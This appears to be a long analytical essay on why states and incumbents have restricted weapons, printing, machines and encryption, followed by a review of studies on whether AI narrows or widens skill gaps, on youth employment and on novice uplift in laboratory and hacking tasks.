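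Landmines are cheap, need little training, and help a small army hold ground against a large one. The great powers opposed the campaign against them, which is not what we would expect if incumbents seek limits on equalizing weapons.

A 1980 agreement required armies to mark minefields and keep mines away from civilians, but many ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries and had killed thousands of civilians. Six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When governments reviewed the 1980 rules in 1995, only 14 supported a ban. The forum worked by consensus, so any one state could block a ban.

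The campaigners and the governments that supported them then left the forum. Canada invited them to Ottawa in 1996 and challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year, and 122 states signed one in 1997. It bans making, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. By 2022 it had 164 members, which had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. Leaving the forum let the campaigners get a complete ban, but it also meant the United States, Russia and China did not have to accept it.

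Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many governments signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after the Cold War because they thought they were giving up a weapon they did not use. Finland and Ukraine spoke of leaving as early as 2014. Scharre and Lamberth cite a Human Rights Watch report that Russia used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Mines help a smaller defender, so they became valuable to these countries once they expected to need defending. The treaty had held among its members partly because most of them were at peace, which is also part of why guns stayed scarce in Japan for 250 years.

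Cluster munitions are harder to assign to a side. They are bombs or shells that scatter many small bomblets, so they most benefit forces with aircraft and heavy artillery. At least 5% of the bomblets typically fail to explode. The United States and Britain dropped about 380,000 bomblets in the Kosovo campaign, which at that rate left some 19,000 unexploded. Many of the groups that had campaigned against mines also campaigned against cluster munitions, and 94 states signed a ban in 2008.

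That ban forbids cluster munitions "under any circumstances", but its definition excludes some, such as artillery shells that release two anti-tank munitions, which Australia made sure it could keep. The United States, Russia and China stayed outside this treaty too. Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, none of which had joined, have used cluster munitions since. No member had used them by 2022, and 29 had destroyed their entire stocks. Lithuania left in 2025.

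### Gas, bullets and lasers

Relative strength explains less about the limits on weapons that people found especially cruel. The first of these, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Russia called the conference that produced it, although Russian engineers had invented the weapon. They had made a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, and by 1867 a version that exploded inside a person. Armies now use light explosive rounds against vehicles, which the text of the declaration forbids, but they have generally not used bullets designed to explode inside the body. Such bullets had little military advantage over ordinary ones, since a soldier wounded by either usually stops fighting.

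The 1899 Hague conference banned bullets that expand on impact. Britain had developed one at its Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta for colonial wars and opposed the ban, but accepted it in 1907. Some of its rivals had backed the ban partly because they expected it to hurt Britain most, so relative strength played a part. The ban has lasted in war, although police are still allowed to use such bullets. Armies can win battles without them, which has made the rule easy to follow.

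#### Poison gas

The Hague delegates also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany fired gas shells in the first winter of the First World War, with little effect. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, its troops opened 5,730 cylinders and released 170 tons of chlorine. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. Germany argued that the ban covered only gas delivered by projectile. Britain and France retaliated with gas of their own, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

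The countries fighting the First World War fired 66 million gas shells, but gas killed about 90,000 people, under 1% of the war's dead. Soldiers with masks usually survived. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol against using gas, though many reserved the right to use it if an enemy did first. All the major powers had gas in the Second World War but almost never used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference between the two wars was experience. In 1914 generals hoped gas might break a stalemate, but by 1939 they knew it would bring retaliation and little advantage.

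The ban on poison gas has protected states that could retaliate better than it has protected people who could not. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and the Syrian government used it against civilians who had no masks. Gas helped the stronger side in these wars, though people also call it the poor country's atomic bomb. A theory based on whether a weapon helps incumbents or challengers would have trouble predicting who should want gas banned.

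#### Blinding lasers

Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross began campaigning against lasers that permanently blind soldiers in 1986, when hardly anyone had built one. Governments agreed to ban them in 1995, after the United States dropped its opposition and ended its own programme. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified the ban, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. No army has put such a weapon into service.

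Scharre and Lamberth say that blinding lasers would have military value and would cause less suffering than killing, which is legal in war. They think armies have held back partly because the ban is narrow. It covers only lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers for aiming, measuring distances and dazzling.

### Sorting the cases again

Scharre and Lamberth's survey ends with a table that lists 44 attempts to limit weapons and the motive for each. Only four are attributed to a desire to "retain political control": the limits on the crossbow, Henry VIII's limits on guns, the Tokugawa limits on guns, and Wassenaar. Taken at face value, this would mean that incumbents rarely restrict weapons to protect their position.

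But the table's motives are close to the reasons that governments gave. It lists the attempt to abolish submarines under reducing civilian casualties, although Britain had far more shipping to protect than anyone else. It lists the missile regime under strategic stability, although Scharre and Lamberth describe that regime and Wassenaar as the same kind of cartel. Sorting the main cases by whom the weapon helped and who asked for the limit gives a different picture. An asterisk marks cases missing from Scharre and Lamberth's table, and a question mark marks doubtful classifications.

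| Who gained from the weapon, and who asked for the limit | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the weaker side; the stronger side asked | Crossbow (?), guns in England (?), guns in Japan, privateers*, submarines, spread of nuclear weapons (?), missile exports (?), conventional arms exports (?) | Japan, privateers and the nuclear treaty mostly held; the export limits held in part; the other three failed |
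| Helped the stronger side; the lagging side asked | Quick-firing guns, 1898*; nuclear ban treaty, 2017* | Leaders accepted neither |
| Helped the stronger side; leaders limited one another | Large warships; weapons in space, on the moon and on the seabed; missile defences; anti-satellite weapons; neutron bombs; medium-range missiles; nuclear launchers | Most held for years; several collapsed when other powers mattered more |
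| Helped the weaker side; campaigners and middle powers asked | Landmines (?) | Held among members until several left |
| No clear side | Exploding bullets, expanding bullets (?), gas, blinding lasers, cluster munitions (?), bombs from balloons (?) | Bullets and lasers held; gas held after 1925, with exceptions; cluster munitions held among members; balloons failed |

Nuclear weapons appear twice because the first row covers their spread to weaker states and the second covers the arsenals of states that already have them.

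Eight cases in the table fit the first prediction, that incumbents restrict equalizing weapons, but only Japan, privateers and submarines fit it clearly. The crossbow decree also covered ordinary bows, Henry VIII was worried about crime and archery, long-range missiles are expensive, and Wassenaar covers too many weapons to classify as a whole. The third row is evidence against the prediction. Leading states limited nine kinds of expensive weapon that they built themselves, so they were about as willing to restrict entrenching weapons as equalizing ones. The prediction holds only if it covers limits that bind challengers and excludes bargains between leaders.

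Only two firm cases support the second prediction, about laggards, and both come from outside the survey. Britain's support for the ban on bombing from balloons might be a third.

### How much so few cases can prove

Watts argues that limits on disruptive weapons usually fail. Only three of the eight in the table's first row mostly held, but that is weak evidence for the claim. If every limit had an even chance of holding, three or fewer out of eight would hold about 36% of the time. Moving the nuclear treaty to another row would leave two successes out of seven, and a result at least that poor would happen about 23% of the time. These calculations also treat the cases as independent, which they are not entirely. Britain wanted both privateers and submarines gone because it depended on merchant shipping, and nearly everything in the third row comes from a single rivalry.

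The list is selective because historians remember attempts that produced a treaty, a famous failure or a long peace. Kuropatkin's plan was a private proposal that his own government soon dropped, and we know about it only because someone later read the papers. Other ministers must have made similar proposals that nobody recorded or studied. If most of these came to nothing, then limits fail more often, and laggards ask for them more often, than the table suggests.

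A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Landmines show that great powers do not always want to restrict a weapon that helps the weak, and the naval treaty shows that leading powers sometimes limit the weapons they are strongest in. Armies with a use for mines also destroyed millions of them, so states do sometimes give up useful weapons.

Records of private discussions are better evidence of motive than a count of treaties. Kuropatkin's estimates of what Russia expected to save, for example, date from months before the tsar's public appeal for peace.

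## Limits on civilian technologies: printing, machines and encryption

AI is mostly a civilian technology, so the weapons cases leave out groups that matter for it, such as firms that profit from selling a new technology and people who lose their living to it. Printing presses, labour-saving machines and encryption software all caused conflicts between such groups, usually with a government on one side.

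### Printing licences in England

The printing press helped critics of rulers by letting a few dissenters reach thousands of readers. It also let newcomers into a trade that established booksellers wanted to keep for themselves. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild for the book trade. The charter allowed only guild members and holders of royal permits to print for sale in England. Its preamble gives the suppression of heresy and sedition as its purpose, and many historians have seen a bargain in which the guild policed the press in return for a monopoly.

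The legal scholar Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that the charter's main purpose was censorship. The Stationers' Company had been asking for a charter since at least 1542. Mary's Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed it with its commitment to Catholic doctrine intact, which would be odd if it was mainly meant for censorship. Of the 1,600 books that the Company registered between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty carried an official licence. The Company probably wanted an ordinary trade privilege, and the crown censored books mainly by other means.

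The Licensing Act of 1662 more clearly served both the crown and the Stationers' Company. Charles II, newly restored after the civil war, blamed the rebellion partly on the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press". The Act required a licence before anyone printed a book, and it protected the Company's rights in the titles it had registered. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) describes a group of printers who asked the king in 1660 to let them leave the Stationers and form their own company, arguing that this was the only way to stop seditious books, but their request failed. Roger L'Estrange, who ran the licensing system for the crown, also distrusted the Stationers because he thought printers and booksellers were undermining the controls.

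The Act lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and came up for renewal again in 1695. The House of Lords wanted to keep it. On 17 April the House of Commons agreed on eighteen reasons to refuse renewal, beginning with the Act's failure to stop seditious books. Most of the others were about trade. The Company had a monopoly on the classical authors, sold poor editions at "extravagant" prices and could keep out better foreign ones. Nearly all imported books had to pass through London, where they could rot while the owner waited for a bishop's delegate to inspect them. Blacksmiths had to notify the Company before making ironwork for a press. The Commons also objected to house searches, and to a ban on "offensive" books that let whoever was in power decide what the word meant.

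In *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008), Deazley traces much of this list to the philosopher John Locke, a friend of the MP who presented it. In his notes, Locke mentions the liberty to print but writes far more about the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". The Lords gave way the day after the list was presented.

The MPs thought they were keeping control of sedition, since the ordinary courts could still punish it. Over the next ten years politicians tried at least twelve times to bring back some regulation of the press, and succeeded only once, with a law against blasphemy. The Stationers kept lobbying too, and in 1710 Parliament passed the first copyright statute. Copyright gave booksellers much of what they had wanted from licensing, so the government probably had fewer allies in the trade for censorship.

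### France kept its printers few

French licensing lasted almost a century longer. Louis XIV's government banned new provincial printers without special approval in 1667, fixed the number of Paris printers at thirty-six in 1686, and set quotas for other towns in 1704. Officials cut the quotas in 1739 and 1759, and the system eventually allowed about 310 printers in the kingdom.

The licensed printers helped to build this system. McLeod (2011), in *Licensing Loyalty*, found that they lobbied officials constantly, claiming that their commercial rivals endangered monarchy and morality. In practice, the posts became family property. When a printer's widow in Dijon resigned in 1780, officials advertised an open competition across the region. Her son answered some forty questions, and no other candidates came when the examiners called for them at the door.

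The government limited who could print but had much less control over what people read, so the limit helped licensed printers more than it helped the king. Hesse's *Publishing and Cultural Politics in Revolutionary Paris, 1789–1810* (1991) describes a large illegal trade supplied from Amsterdam, Geneva, Neuchâtel and other places across the border, and from hidden presses in France. Many licensed publishers took part in it. Malesherbes, who ran the royal book trade office until 1763, said that anyone who read only legal books was a century behind the times.

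French licensing collapsed with the monarchy after 1789, and by 1793 anyone could own a press. Napoleon brought regulation back in 1810, in a form that suited the big printers. England gave up licensing much earlier, probably in part because the monopoly's customers and competitors could complain to a parliament with the power to end it, though the two countries also differed in other ways.

### Guilds, mobs and machines

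Craftsmen had similar reasons to keep out machines. A loom that wove several ribbons at once helped newcomers compete with skilled weavers, but it also helped merchants who could afford such looms compete with weavers who could not. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) collects examples of resistance from older histories. In 1397 Cologne banned its tailors from using a machine that pressed pinheads. In 1561 Nuremberg's council, under pressure from the metal turners' guild, acted against a coppersmith who had improved the lathe. Danzig's council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom drowned in 1579.

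In eighteenth-century England, weavers and spinners with little political influence wrecked machines. They attacked the house of John Kay, who had invented a faster weaving shuttle, and one of Richard Arkwright's spinning mills. Such attacks could ruin an inventor but rarely kept a machine out of use permanently, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that groups without political power seldom stop a technology.

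The list dates the attack on Arkwright's mill to 1768, a year before he patented his machine, but the attack happened in 1779. It also leaves out the machines that guilds accepted. Comin and Hobijn themselves call this kind of evidence anecdotal and tried to replace it with statistics.

#### Measuring the effect of lobbying

The 2006 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper covers 20 technologies, from steamships to industrial robots, in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. Nobody has good records of how hard old industries lobbied in each country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the effect of lobbying indirectly.

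They assumed that lobbying against a new technology works only if the old one is nearly as good. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so no regulation could have kept customers using the mail. The telephone was less than three times as fast as the telegraph, so a hostile rule could delay it. They also assumed that lobbying is cheaper in a country that is undemocratic or under military rule, that has weak courts, or whose legislature can pass what it likes. If lobbying matters, these features should slow the telephone more than the telegraph. In simplified form, the equation is

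y = a + b·X + c·R + d·(I × R) + error

Here y is how widely a country uses a technology in a given period, and a is the usual level for that technology at that time. X covers income, schooling and electricity, and R describes the government. I is 1 if the technology had a close rival and 0 if not. The number d measures how much more the type of government matters when there is an old industry to protect.

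All four features of government had the predicted extra effect. Comin and Hobijn put the variance in the use of technologies with close rivals at 0.9 and the "dispersion" due to lobbying at 0.46, and conclude that lobbying accounts for half of the variation. The paper does not make clear whether 0.46 is a variance or a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, lobbying accounts for only about a quarter of the variation (0.46² ÷ 0.9).

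The method also attributes to lobbying anything else that makes such governments slow to adopt technologies with close rivals. In 1930, for example, Japan's Ministry of Railways planned to take over bus and truck services to protect its own trains, and it did not need to be lobbied to do so. The score for each country's courts dates from the early 1980s but is applied to two centuries, and its effect disappears under stricter controls. When Comin and Hobijn used only changes within each country over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant, although the effect of the legislature remained. The results held up better when they counted only old industries with large fixed costs, which have more profit to defend.

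Comin and Hobijn's case studies show how an old industry can use the state to slow new technology. In 1931 Japan's older cotton spinners got their industry included under a law that limited output. From 1935 the newest spindles had to stand idle more than older ones, so buying better machines brought less benefit. Comin and Hobijn also blame China's slow start with railways on boat owners and officials who profited from river transport. China had 829 kilometres of track by the end of the nineteenth century, about a third as much as Portugal. China's rulers also resisted railways because they feared that railways would help foreign armies.

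In most of these cases the old industry only delayed the new technology. Comin and Hobijn's model assumes that the new technology always replaces the old one eventually, and they studied countries that did become rich. Their paper is therefore evidence about how long limits last, but it offers little evidence about whether any of them could be permanent.

### Encryption and the American export controls

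Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Making a key longer adds almost no work for the user, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would have taken about seven trillion trillion years. Anyone with a home computer could therefore keep a secret from even the richest intelligence agency, unless the agency stole the key or found a flaw in the software.

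The United States had the most to lose from the spread of encryption, because it gathered much of its intelligence by intercepting foreign messages. American officials had worried about public research on codes since the 1970s. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

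By the early 1990s, American law let people use any encryption within the United States, but companies generally could not export mass-market software with keys longer than 40 bits. Netscape, for example, made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

In April 1993 the US government proposed a compromise for telephones, the Clipper chip. The chip used a strong secret code that the NSA had designed, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. Civil libertarians objected that the government would hold keys to private conversations, and companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a phone that the US government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat the system. Each call had to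 carry data that identified the chip to the police, but only a 16-bit checksum protected those data, so a user could find a fake that worked by trying about 65,536 values. Few people outside the government bought the phones.

The government then tried to use the export rules as a bargaining tool, easing them for products with "key recovery", meaning a spare key that officials could obtain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government had retreated from that requirement by 1998, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. Companies and privacy groups complained that the draft rules were still too strict, and the final rules of January 2000 were looser.

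Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw the new rules as a victory. Both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Whitfield Diffie had co-invented a way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. In an introduction to the paper, they measured seven years of work by the "improved environment for Sun development and Sun marketing". Both had defended privacy in public, so this is another case where commercial interest matched conviction.

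#### How the code got out

Anyone could carry the mathematics of encryption abroad. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread overseas through the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a newer version and turned them back into working software. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled that source code was constitutionally protected speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules first.

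Foreign companies could also sell strong encryption. COCOM, the Western allies' export-control group, lifted its controls on mass-market encryption software in 1991, and most members followed, according to Koops (2005), *Crypto Law Survey*. The United States kept its own stricter rules for years before relaxing them. By the end of the decade, comparable foreign products were easy to get, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*.

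After 2000, Washington still reviewed products before sale and required licences to sell strong encryption to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). But the broader limit did not return, even after the terrorist attacks of 2001, as the title of a later article by Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, suggests. The controls probably let American intelligence read foreign messages for some extra years, though nobody outside the agencies can say how many.

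### Profit from spread, and the cost of copying

The crown, the Stationers and the NSA all fit the prediction that incumbents try to limit equalizing technologies, but the American software companies do not. They led the world market and still fought for encryption to spread, because the controls bound them and left their foreign rivals free. The Stationers, by contrast, had supported licensing because it bound their rivals. Both positions fit Salop and Scheffman's point about raising rivals' costs.

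Software companies gave encryption a kind of defender that most weapons lack. Arms makers also want to export, but their main customers are governments, which can refuse to buy from them. Sun and Netscape sold to many private customers and could argue that export controls were costing American jobs and sales.

Copying software also costs almost nothing. The Tokugawa could limit guns by paying a few gunsmiths, and French officials could count printing shops, because making another gun or book took skilled workers and equipment. Once one person had posted PGP abroad, it no longer mattered much to someone who wanted it how many American companies obeyed the rules. The prediction that limits hold when few actors control supply therefore applies to software only if those actors control every copy and none leaks.

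An open-weight AI model is almost as easy to copy as PGP, which is a problem for any proposal to restrict such models. But PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest AI models need expensive chips that governments can try to control. AI models also become outdated sooner. Well-designed encryption from the late 1990s can still protect a message today, but an AI model from 2023 is far behind the best current models. Delaying copying by a year or two would have achieved little against encryption, but it could still set back a follower in AI considerably.

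## Trials and payroll data: what AI does for individuals

Guild weavers opposed looms that let less skilled people do their work. AI at first seemed to pose the same threat to today's experts, because weaker workers usually gained the most in early studies using models from 2020 to 2023.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer-support agents as their company gave them, group by group, an AI assistant that suggested replies. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of the professionals in an online writing experiment. In a similar experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues ran three experiments with a tool that suggests code to software developers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

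| Study | People | Average effect | Weaker or newer workers | Stronger or more experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30–34% more | Little change |
| Writing | 444 | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
| Consulting | 758 | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Quality up 43% | Quality up 17% |
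| Programming | 4,867 | 26% more tasks | Larger gains | Smaller gains |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread. Someone who starts in the middle of a group and improves by 0.45 SD overtakes about a sixth of the group.

The support assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it passed their methods on to novices, but the best agents had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI shortened customer-service chats and raised ratings, but also found signs that it disrupted the routines of top performers. The consulting study included a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, and consultants who used AI were less likely to get it right.

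Employees of the same firm have passed the same hiring process, so they differ less than people in general. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults in late 2025, some with little education beyond high school and others at least halfway through a degree. Each read several documents about a business problem and wrote to an imaginary boss with a diagnosis and a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. With GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139 SD, about a quarter as large.

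Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, but still trailed the more educated AI users by 0.2 SD. People who relied heavily on AI wrote good replies even with little effort, but did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked at the task. A good reply was therefore weaker evidence that the writer understood the problem, which matters to an employer choosing whom to promote.

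### Business advice in Kenya

The Argentine task took about 20 minutes and came with all the information needed. Running a business is more open-ended, and AI advice may not suit the particular shop or town. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant built on GPT-4 and tracked their revenues and profits. The assistant had no detectable effect on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If a strong business earned twice as much as a weak one beforehand, changes of that size would leave it earning about 2.6 times as much.

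Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Strong entrepreneurs were apparently better at spotting which suggestions would work for them. The gain for strong businesses is less certain than the loss for weak ones, but Cruces and colleagues mention a similar result from a university debating competition, where more able debaters gained more from AI.

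### Directing and checking agents

Later tools include coding agents, which leave the user mainly to decide what to build and to judge the result.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in a randomised trial in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own open-source projects. It started a second trial that August with newer agents and 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, also compatible with no effect.

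METR thinks the true gain is larger than it measured, because its method no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks AI helps most. It also had no novices, so it doesn't show whether experts now gain more than beginners.

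Several smaller studies suggest that skill at using AI has become important in itself:

- Industrial robotics engineers who tried an agent on two "focus days" completed no more tasks, worked no faster and built nothing that functioned better. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) attributes this largely to their inexperience with agents, and expects the results to improve with practice.
- *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who analysed data with an agent while thinking aloud. Experts broke the plan into parts and questioned the output, while novices pasted in requests and accepted what came back. Both could produce work that looked finished, but expertise mattered more to whether it was valid and whether the person could defend it.
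- Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with ordinary resources. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained from AI. People who were good at questioning it and checking its answers gained a lot, and the others gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts narrowed the differences.

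Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who seemed to be novices in the subject of their task reached a verified success, such as a program that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate knowledge or better. Novices were also more likely to give up when something went wrong. Experts did only modestly better than intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit.

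Knowing how to program mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. An accountant who knows which rules a script must follow may no longer need a programmer to write it. The agent narrowed the gap between programmers and other professionals, but people who understood their own field still did better with it.

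These sessions were not a trial, and Anthropic sells the product. Claude also judged the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a confident, precise user could score higher on both without achieving more.

Larger studies of programmers have found different groups gaining most from AI. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti and colleagues examined over 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers and found that less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers through three generations of coding tools and found larger effects among the less active ones. Less active developers are not necessarily less skilled, since an expert may post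 little code in public. Neither study assigned the tools at random. The trials by Cui and colleagues are better evidence that early coding tools helped junior developers most, but they provide little evidence about agents.

### Why the direction can change

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. AI narrowed gaps when it supplied know-how that weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good. It widened them, or did harm, when users had to decide what to accept. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, add that the effect can reverse as AI improves. In many versions of their model, inequality first falls and then rises.

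A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a job consists of drafting and checking, and a worker's output is the product of the two skills. An expert scores 8 on both, while a novice scores 2 on drafting and 4 on checking. Each uses AI for any task that AI would do better than they would.

| What AI can do | Expert's output | Novice's output | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
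| Nothing | 64 | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Draft at level 6 | 64 | 24 | 2.7 | 40 |
| Draft at level 20 | 160 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Draft at level 20 and check at level 10 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 |

An AI that drafts at level 6 helps only the novice, much as the support assistant did. An AI that drafts at level 20 helps both workers, but the expert checks twice as well and so gains twice as much from each further improvement. Directing a coding agent is closer to this second case. If AI also checks better than the expert, the two workers become equal only because neither contributes anything, and the employer has no reason to pay the expert more and perhaps no reason to pay either.

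The effect of AI also depends on which part of a job it takes over. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. A chatbot handled the first contact and screened out people who were not interested, which left the agents with the harder conversations. Less skilled agents slowed down, while skilled ones kept their speed or improved. The experiment was small, but the same could happen in many jobs where beginners start on the easy cases.

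### Junior and senior jobs

Trials that find large gains for novices don't show whether firms will want to employ more novices. Novices who resolve 34% more issues an hour are better value, but a company with a fixed number of issues would need about a quarter fewer hours of their work.

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month to compare jobs by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three-fifths. The number of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace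 with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Young workers lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little. The declines were mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it as a helper, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. On this evidence, AI favours incumbents in the job market, even though it favoured challengers in the early trials.

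Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. Other things had changed around the time ChatGPT arrived, including the amount of remote work and interest rates, which had risen sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the pattern holds when they allow for both and when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

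They concede three weaknesses. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. It is also larger in ADP's data, which overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. The education result is hard to interpret because the market for new graduates may have weakened for unrelated reasons, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that a degree provides. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

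Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared American firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, and also found that junior employment fell at the adopters while senior employment did not. But firms that already planned to hire fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours across eleven exposed occupations. Users there reported saving about 2.8% of their working time in 2024, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), so a large effect on jobs would have been surprising. The Danish data also predate most use of agents. Other explanations do not easily account for both the age pattern and the link to automation, so AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody knows how much.

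### Novices in the laboratory

Narrowing skill gaps is welcome in an office but could be dangerous in a biology laboratory, where lack of skill has helped to keep harmful work out of reach. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience did a series of practical tasks without guidance. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest had only the internet.

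Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The AI group tended to get further, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

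One of the organisers wrote in an essay published by METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions. AI had already beaten experts on written tests. In a smaller study of computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The laboratory work also required practical skill, and mistakes in the models' advice hurt the results.

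The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported more worrying findings in 2025. According to the UK government's summary, AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that this work included hard practical tasks in the institute's internal studies.

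The disagreement may be partly due to timing. Four new frontier models came out while the 153 novices were still in the laboratory. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect, and the 2025 result offers little reassurance about current models.

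A trial of hacking skills had results much like those of the biology trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gave AI to half of 157 participants and found mostly insignificant effects on completing a whole attack, with limited signs that novices gained more than people with technical training.

### Performance, pay and power

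Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, notes that these trials give everyone the same task, while workers in the economy do different ones. The less educated Argentines came close to the more educated on a business email, but many people like them have jobs that involve no such emails. They would gain only if employers started hiring them for office work. If employers did this widely, pay for office work would probably fall, which would narrow one gap at the expense of the people already in those jobs.

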